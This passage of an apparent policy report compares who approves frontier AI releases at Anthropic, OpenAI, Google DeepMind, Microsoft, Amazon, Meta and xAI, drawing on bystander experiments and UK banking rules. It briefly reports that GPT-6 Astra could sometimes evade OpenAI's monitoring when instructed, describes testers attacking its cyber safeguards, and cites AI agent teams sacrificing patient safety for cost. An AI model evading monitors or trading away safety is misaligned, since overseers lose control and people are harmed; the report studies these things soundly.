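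The LTBT can ask for a review that does consider this. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, as of August, the trustees had not used this power for that month's report. He thought they should at least do so next time.

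Unless the LTBT requests one, an external review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that a report omits too much, so the chief executive can't prevent a review by denying it. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, based on whether it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and its expectations of future models, although it had assessed that its newest model probably did not meet it. It is therefore unclear whether any current model would trigger a compulsory review.

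External reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that one part of the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of model use cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. The policy does not require the chief executive or the RSO to reply to such a finding or reconsider their decision.

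The timing also limits external review. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, so the reviewers usually start after the decision. The company says it will try to have them finish before the board and the trust review the report. It has also begun working with evaluators placed inside the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that these evaluators have access similar to an employee's. They could learn of a problem much earlier, but version 3.4 gives them no part in the decision.

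### How the assignment has changed since 2023

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, already committed Anthropic to appointing a responsible scaling officer. It left less to that officer's judgment, because it specified tests in advance and required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a danger level in them. The board had to approve the tests beforehand.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this arrangement. Instead of having to use tests specified in advance, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. The company explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the chief executive and the RSO decided whether the argument was good enough. If they chose to proceed, they had to share their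 decision with the board and the LTBT first.

A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" rather than on test results. The commenter had little faith in the original rules either, since Anthropic could decide after the fact that a test had been too conservative. The change did move power from a written rule, and from the board that approved the tests, to two executives. It also made those executives easier to hold responsible, because they could no longer say they had only applied a test result.

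The two updates in 2025 changed capability thresholds and security standards but not who made the decisions. Version 3.0, in February 2026, withdrew the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and introduced Risk Reports. It kept the chief executive and the RSO as the decision-makers and required the board and the LTBT to approve cases that relied on marginal risk. Anthropic now notifies both bodies "following approval" of a report and no longer promises to inform them before moving forward. They may still hear before a release if Anthropic approves the report early enough, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

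In 2024 Anthropic said only that the two executives would "likely" seek comments from staff before deciding high-stakes cases. It now commits to collecting internal comments on every Risk Report before the report goes to the executives.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund thought the reports valuable but wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since it set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. They suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability, which they thought would be a small burden on the company. Anthropic has not adopted this proposal, but its April update partly addressed their complaint by giving the LTBT power over external review.

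The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve them, in consultation with the LTBT, and Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The company published five versions between February and July 2026.

### What the policy leaves open

It is clear who decides when the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer agree, but there is no procedure for resolving a disagreement. The report goes to both of them for approval, so the natural reading is that either can stop a release by refusing.

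The force of the RSO's refusal depends on who can remove the RSO, which the policy also does not specify. It calls the officer "a designated member of staff" but does not identify who designates them. If the chief executive does, he could replace an officer who would not approve a model, and the new officer could approve the same report a week later. The board would hear of the decision, but the policy would not require anyone to tell it why the officer had changed. The refusal would be much harder to get around if only the board could appoint or remove the RSO.

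It's also uncertain how far the two executives answer to the board and the LTBT for an ordinary decision. Both bodies receive the report, and the trustees get regular briefings at which they can presumably ask questions. The policy does not oblige the chief executive or the RSO to answer them or to defend the decision, and Bovens's definition of accountability centers on such an obligation. The directors could demand an explanation under their general powers over the company. The trustees could replace most of the directors, but this is a drastic way to get an answer about one model.

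The board and the trust receive the reasoning behind a decision and the objections to it, and the board also gets quarterly updates on complaints. Most of this information comes from the company's management, including the people whose decision the board and the trust are judging, so the trust's power to bring in its own reviewers matters.

Anthropic's framework is weakest on what happens after a wrong decision. If Anthropic confirms a report of noncompliance, it promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which could mean anything from rewriting a procedure to dismissing an executive. It does not specify who would act against the RSO or the chief executive, or whether a breach could reverse a release. It may tell the public about a serious breach but does not have to. The promise also covers only noncompliance, so it would not apply if the two executives followed every step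 and still approved a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

Courts and regulators may not enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses its legal obligations in other documents, including a separate compliance framework that Williams and Freund mention. A company decision that breaches the policy therefore does not necessarily breach the framework that California law requires Anthropic to follow.

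In its first review of its own compliance, in 2024, Anthropic disclosed several minor failures. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and run tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk to safety. It announced no penalties and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

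## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers: executives, advisory groups and councils

At Anthropic, the same two executives judge the evidence and make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive decides whether to follow its advice. Google DeepMind assigns approval to councils and review forums, while most other developers leave it to a group of executives.

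### From test results to a recommendation at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the company's frontier safety framework, covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each capability, a model that reaches the High threshold needs, before release, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

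Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a novice make a known pathogen. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG.

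The group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can determine that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. If the scores stayed below the levels chosen in advance, it can conclude that the model needs no further action.

For a model that has crossed the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm and the safeguards against each, with evidence of how well they work. It must also estimate the remaining risk and disclose any notable limitations. The SAG can then recommend release or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

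An evaluator who thinks the filters were given only easy tests would want her objection listed among those limitations. Anthropic collects comments from other staff on its draft reports, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent step. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The advisers therefore have to consider disruption to the business before the chief executive does. Responsibilities would be clearer if the advisers reported the danger and left him to decide how much disruption it justified.

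The SAG makes some decisions itself. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and a model it excludes would not have to go through the later steps. It also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

### The chief executive or a delegate

"OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes the final decision on all of the SAG's recommendations. This person decides whether to release the model and accepts any risk that remains after the safeguards. Because one person decides, OpenAI avoids the deadlock that could occur between the two decision-makers in Anthropic's policy.

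The option to delegate makes it less clear who decides. OpenAI does not commit to announcing when the chief executive has delegated a decision, or to whom. It promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but not how leadership responded to the advice.

The chief executive or delegate also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the members as safety leaders from different parts of the company. They serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. A member who recommends against an important launch therefore depends for another term on the person he or she has opposed.

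Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by refusing to finish its review. This rule makes sense in an emergency, when the chief executive might need to withdraw a model before a committee could meet, but OpenAI did not limit it to emergencies, for which it has a separate fast-track procedure. As written, the rule would also let the chief executive release the weapons model before the group had made a recommendation.

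The SAG is therefore an adviser on releases, but it can still make a bad decision harder to hide. If it recommends against a release, OpenAI has to keep a record of its reasons, and hundreds of employees could ask to see a summary.

OpenAI also requires fewer approvals than Anthropic when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, with no extra approval, if it can confirm what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic needs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a report in which a similar argument plays a major role.

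OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework itself and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that govern his own decisions, though the board can reverse his approval. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the company's policy.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

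The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board, oversees these decisions. Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. The framework gives "the Board" the power to reverse a decision or order a different course of action. On that wording, the power to overrule belongs to the full board rather than the committee.

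OpenAI does not require either body to approve a model before release, and its framework sets no deadline for sending the committee the SAG's recommendation. The directors could order OpenAI to withdraw the weapons model once they learned of a problem, but someone might already have used it.

The committee has stronger powers outside the framework. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, set conditions for not objecting. One was that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would have allowed the release. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw from that condition than to rewrite its own framework.

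These powers let the committee say no to the chief executive, but they do not make it a regular decision-maker, because a release can go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, already gave the board the power to reverse leadership's decisions, and version 2 keeps the sentence that grants it. The bigger change was in how the board would find out about decisions it might want to reverse.

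OpenAI (2023) planned for its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board. When the SAG's chair forwarded a case to leadership, the board would also receive it. The directors were to receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask". Leadership also had to consult the board when appointing the SAG.

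Version 2 contains none of these commitments, though OpenAI may still brief the directors as often as before. The SSC can still demand information, but its members have to know enough to ask for it. In the weapons example, the directors would previously have received the SAG's draft recommendation at the same time as the chief executive, but now they might hear of it only if he chose to tell them or they asked for it.

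The company also weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations, on a schedule set by the SAG or at the request of leadership or the board. Under version 2, OpenAI uses outside testers if they are available and it decides that a release warrants them.

Another change gave OpenAI's decision-makers more discretion. The first version of the framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Staff measured this by repeating the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI later called that approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. It can now release a model with High capability if the chief executive accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic had made a similar change in 2024. The change made it more important for both companies' boards to see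 the evidence, but OpenAI reduced what its board would receive automatically.

Version 2 added some useful provisions. It makes explicit that leadership accepts the remaining risk, so a chief executive could hardly claim to have only endorsed the SAG's findings. It also lets any employee report a suspected violation under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. If OpenAI confirms the report, it promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Anthropic uses the same phrase, and both companies are equally vague about what would happen to a chief executive.

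### The Frontier Governance Framework of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The new framework applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

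The new document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. For details of how OpenAI decides on a release, readers still need the appendix to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

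A regulator can therefore tell which company to pursue, but the document does not identify an executive who must explain the decision. This is the one of Bovens's four approaches that holds only the organisation responsible. Under the European code, developers should assign risk management to particular executives. The public document is a summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU, and OpenAI may assign these duties there.

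The directors of OpenAI Ireland are new overseers, at least on paper. Their independence is doubtful because a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors.

OpenAI is more specific about who may propose changes to the new document, including the SAG, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish directors "for oversight" and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. The section, titled "Update and approval process", does not identify who approves the changes.

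OpenAI does not appear to have changed these roles since. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) recorded a formatting-only edit to the document's web page on 10 September. The Preparedness Framework also seems to have stayed at version 2. OpenAI used that version's Critical threshold for cyberattacks when it assessed a new model in August 2026.

### What the public learned about Astra's approval

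That model was Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

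On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release.

The company had therefore made at least four important decisions in less than a month: to treat the model as potentially Critical, to restart the training run, to accept the safeguards, and to release the model. Under the framework, the SAG should have assessed the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate should have made the final decisions. OpenAI attributed all four decisions to "we". Neither post mentions the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive, nor does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release.

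This does not mean that anyone skipped a step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and it disclosed a good deal about Astra, some of it unfavourable. When testers tried to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring when testers instructed it to. An outsider could use these results to question the release, but could not tell whether the SAG had recommended it, whether any member had objected, or whether the chief executive had made the decision himself.

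OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff if the model seems to be misbehaving during internal use. These staff can halt individual tasks without going to the chief executive, but their power is limited to one task at a time and doesn't extend beyond internal use.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's councils have more power than the SAG because they can approve or refuse response plans. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If early tests suggested that a model was approaching a dangerous capability, staff would write a response plan for one or more of these councils to review and approve.

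A model that reached a dangerous capability for misuse also needed a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind would make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the argument adequate. In the weapons example, the evaluator's results would go into the safety case, and a council that found the case unconvincing could hold back the release.

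Even this version left it unclear which councils Google would use. It introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so Google could use one, all three, or some other body, and it included no method for choosing among them.

Later versions are less specific. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, gave the decision on a safety case to "the appropriate governance function", and version 3.1 (2026) uses the same phrase. Version 3.1 requires this unnamed function to accept the remaining risk before any external release of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds, and before some high-risk internal uses. In the governance section, Google states that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities, but does not name a council or an executive. Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's website in late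 July 2026.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the new version's lower risk thresholds and stronger security but called for more substance on governance. The reviewer pointed out that the framework does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's staff may understand these arrangements, but an outside overseer would have to ask Google what they were before checking whether they had been followed.

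Google gives a more concrete answer in its *Progress Report* (February 2026), where it says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and "approves model releases". The forum is probably all or part of the governance function in the framework, but Google does not connect the two. Its description of the forum also leaves out who the members are and how they reach a decision.

The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises the board and management on the long-term risks and benefits of advanced AI, but Google does not give it a role in approving individual models.

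### Can a council answer for a decision?

A council can be a named decision-maker if the policy specifies which council decides and people can find out who its members are and how each voted. In an appeal court, for example, several judges decide a case together, but each signs the judgment or writes a dissent, so people can see who was responsible.

Giving the decision to several people also has advantages over giving it to one. An evaluator who can't convince the chair might convince another member. A chief executive who wants a different answer would have to replace or persuade several people, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can reject the SAG's advice. If the council is small, an overseer could fairly hold every member responsible, as Bovens allowed for cabinets.

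These advantages depend on rules that Google has not published. If the Launch Review forum needs unanimous agreement, every member has a veto and can fairly be asked why they did not use it. If the chair decides after hearing the others, the chair is the decision-maker and the rest are advisers. If the forum merely keeps discussing until nobody objects, it resembles the nine-person meeting in the earlier example.

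Google's published arrangement is therefore closer to shared responsibility than to a named decision-maker. It still improves on the AI principles, because Google can't release a model until a group has accepted the risk. Google could make it much easier to hold someone responsible by publishing the forum's membership and voting rule, without handing the decision to a single executive.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

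The other large developers assign safety decisions to executives more often than to councils. The wording below comes from frameworks they published in 2025, and any of these developers may have reassigned the decisions since.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025, which has the same name as OpenAI's newer document, leaves the final decision to the "Executive Officers" in charge of its AI governance programme, "or their delegates". Staff send them the test results and a recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also consider whether staff tried in good faith to discover what the model could do. This makes it harder for an officer to blame a bad decision on weak tests. But the framework refers to the officers in the plural, does not name them, and lets them delegate. It mentions board oversight only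 in general terms.

Under Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, the testing team must report a dangerous result to the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes the "go/no-go decision". Amazon does not say whether "senior leadership" means the people who receive the report. If it does, one of the people deciding also runs the team that built the model.

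Meta's "leadership team" can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Research or product teams first review the risk that remains, and specialists from other fields join them when necessary. A product team that wants a launch may therefore help assess the launch's risks. Meta does not identify the leadership team's members, so it would be hard to tell whether they were independent of that product.

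xAI, which makes the Grok models, provides for "risk owners" in its framework of August 2025. It gives the example of one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. This comes closer than the other three to making an individual responsible for a particular danger. However, the owner's job is to reduce the risk, and xAI does not give that person the power to approve or refuse a model. If the owner for weapons thought the safeguards were too weak and the product lead disagreed, the framework would not settle who prevailed.

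### How the developers compare

None of these frameworks commits the developer to disclosing which individual approved a particular release, though at Anthropic and OpenAI an outsider can work out which office should have approved it.

| Developer | Who decides | Who advises | Who can overrule | Person or office identified | Does the public learn who approved a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
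| Anthropic (2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, together | Internal reviewers, and usually outside experts | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; otherwise the board, through its general powers | Two offices | Only the offices responsible |
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Board; Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | One office, with an unnamed delegate possible | Only the office responsible; the announcements about Astra named no approver |
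| Google DeepMind (2026) | "Appropriate governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves model releases | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers | Not specified | A forum, without its members | No commitment |
| Microsoft (2025) | "Executive Officers" or their delegates | Staff who assess the model | Board, in general terms | A group of offices | No commitment |
| Amazon (2025) | "Senior leadership" | Testing team | Not specified | Offices for those who receive the report, but only a group for the decision | No commitment |
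| Meta (2025) | "A leadership team" | Research or product teams, with specialists when needed | Not specified | Neither | No commitment |
| xAI (2025) | Not specified | Risk owners, in effect | Not specified | A role for each risk, but none for the release | No commitment |

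## The case for naming one person, with evidence from other fields

Naming one decision-maker should make it easier to hold somebody responsible after a bad release. Supporters also expect that person to decide more carefully beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested that expectation on decisions to release AI models. The nearest evidence comes from psychology experiments, banking and company accounts.

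### Why one person might decide better

In the nine-person meeting described earlier, each member can assume that someone else has read the full test results. If the company's policy makes the chief executive the decider, he has less excuse for assuming this. He also has a selfish reason to ask for the results, because the directors may later want to know why he went ahead without reading them, and he won't be able to answer that the meeting decided.

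Naming him also helps the people around him. The evaluator who thinks the filters were given only easy tests knows whom she has to convince. If she writes to him, he can't claim afterwards that nobody warned him.

Developers have explained their appointments only briefly. xAI wrote that it would designate risk owners to foster accountability. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, gave a fuller argument in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. He observed that responsibility for managing AI risks is often unclear, and argued that assigning the roles explicitly would help companies find risks that nobody covers.

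Such gaps are easy to create. One team may test whether a model knows how to grow a pathogen, and another may test whether users can get round its filters in general. Both could pass the model without anyone checking whether the filters catch questions about growing pathogens. A person responsible for the whole of biological risk would have to ask about this.

### Bystanders in an emergency

The best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, by the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968). They were responding to an inaccurate newspaper report that 38 people had watched a murder in New York without helping, but the experiment does not depend on that report.

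Students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices they heard were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he seemed to have one and begged for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

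Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's microphone cut out, about two minutes into his turn. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The three groups took an average of 52, 93 and 166 seconds to respond.

The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected them. If colleagues are equally bad at noticing the effect, members of a release meeting could sincerely deny that they had relied on one another.

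A larger group also contains more people who might help. Darley and Latané calculated that after the first minute, the victim would probably have got help from somebody whatever the size of the group. Sharing the responsibility therefore mainly delayed help, and delay matters less to a company that reviews a model over several weeks.

The experiment was small, with 13 students tested in each of the smallest and largest group sizes and 26 in the middle one. The students were also strangers who could not talk to each other, whereas colleagues can ask who has read the test results. Some students were the only witness, but nobody picked one listener out of five and made that person responsible, as a frontier safety framework does when it names a decision-maker.

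### Teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested an appointment of this kind in *Aligning AI Teams*, but among AI agents rather than people. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the results showed which one the agents had favoured.

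With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not work, and neither did having the agents review each other's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three of the models and unevenly for the other two. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager worked reliably.

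To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, and for 76% of the improvement that came with a safety lead.

In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, a safety lead alone helped only inconsistently, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

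This study tested AI agents from a single developer, not companies. The agents had no careers to protect and no shares that might rise after a launch. But the experiment does distinguish the effect of telling everyone to care about safety from the effect of giving one member both the duty and the power to act. Companies that declare safety to be everyone's responsibility have done only the first, which failed in this experiment. The safety lead could also fix a problem directly, whereas an adviser such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend that someone else do so.

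### When having to explain yourself helps

The bystander experiment tested whether people act at all. A chief executive about to approve a model is already acting, so the case for naming him depends on whether expecting to be questioned makes him think more carefully.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision, not just the result.

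People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed to a choice tend to spend their effort defending it. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff at several advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other studies that linked accountability to wasted resources, poor performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

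A chief executive who answers to directors keen on a launch knows which decision they would prefer. If he has promised customers a launch date without waiting for the test results, the directors' questions will also come too late to make him more open-minded. He would have more reason to think carefully if he knew from the start that well-informed people with no stake in the launch would examine his reasoning.

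Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal to judge a decision-maker by a written record fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since experiments have tended to favour judging people by how they decided. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of those experiments, also notes gaps in them. In discussing how to improve intelligence analysis, the US National Academies wanted carefully controlled field trials of any new accountability scheme, to check that its benefits outweighed its unwanted effects. No AI developer appears to have run such a trial on its release decisions.

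### The British rules for senior bankers

The United Kingdom has applied the idea to its financial industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

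For a senior manager, the regime works as follows:

1. The bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each person in a senior role, such as the chief executive, the head of finance or the chair of the risk committee. It also draws up a map of how the responsibilities fit together.
2. The bank checks that the candidate is fit for the role, and a regulator then has to approve the appointment. The regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets.
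3. Once in the role, the manager must take reasonable steps to control his or her part of the business and keep it within the rules. Under a separate "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.
4. A regulator that finds a manager at fault can impose a fine or a ban. The employer may also withhold or recover part of the manager's bonus.

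The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms and senior managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Among respondents, 94% of managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. But firms have good reason to please their regulator, and the Authority advised caution about the answers. Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms the Authority regulated.

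In a separate survey of bank employees, the share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise is consistent with the regime working, but the survey also expanded to cover a wider range of staff over those years. All British banks joined the regime at once, so there was no similar group outside it for comparison.

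The regulator's records show less activity than the surveys might suggest. In about four and a half years, firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority of only 16 cases of disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, across roughly 7,850 senior roles. The Authority had never formally rejected a candidate, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020. Firms had cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the Authority could not tell whether the regime had any effect beyond that of its earlier rules on pay.

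There were also signs of the defensiveness that Lerner and Tetlock would predict. *SMCR* describes a survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, in which some members complained that the regime had led people to focus on recording their decisions instead of looking at the firm's culture as a whole.

The UK government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers promised to repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set their own requirements. They also plan to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying a regulator, without waiting for approval. Managers appointed this way would still have the same personal duties.

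The regulators proposed detailed rules in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority accepted that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* similarly worried about unsuitable appointments. After ten years, ministers are prepared to give up much of the paperwork and some of the vetting, but they still want a named individual. This shows that they think naming someone is worth keeping, but it doesn't show that the practice has reduced misconduct.

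### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB still ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and planned to move to a new platform built by SABIS, a supplier owned by TSB's Spanish parent company. Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before joining the bank.

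The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that on 5 April 2018, in the weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying partly on assurances from its own suppliers, some of whom had described only what they expected to do. Parts of the system that had already gone live had run into problems. Abarca nevertheless wrote in a memo recommending the move that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. The board's papers did not include the letter.

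TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed for many of them, all 550 branches had problems, and some of the difficulties lasted for months.

The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. It acted under a conduct rule for senior managers, not the duty of responsibility. It fined him because it found that he had relied too heavily on the letter and had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems, not simply because the move had failed. The two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration* in Scottish Financial News.

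A chief executive who approved an AI model because the safety staff assured him that its filters worked would be in much the same position. Someone applying the British standard would ask whether he had seen the test results, whether any tests were unfinished, and what he had done about earlier failures.

The written responsibilities made it easy to establish whose job it was to check on SABIS, but Abarca still did not check carefully enough. His fine, which came five years after the failure, may have made other managers more cautious, but one case isn't enough to show that it did.

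### Signed accounts and bank risk officers

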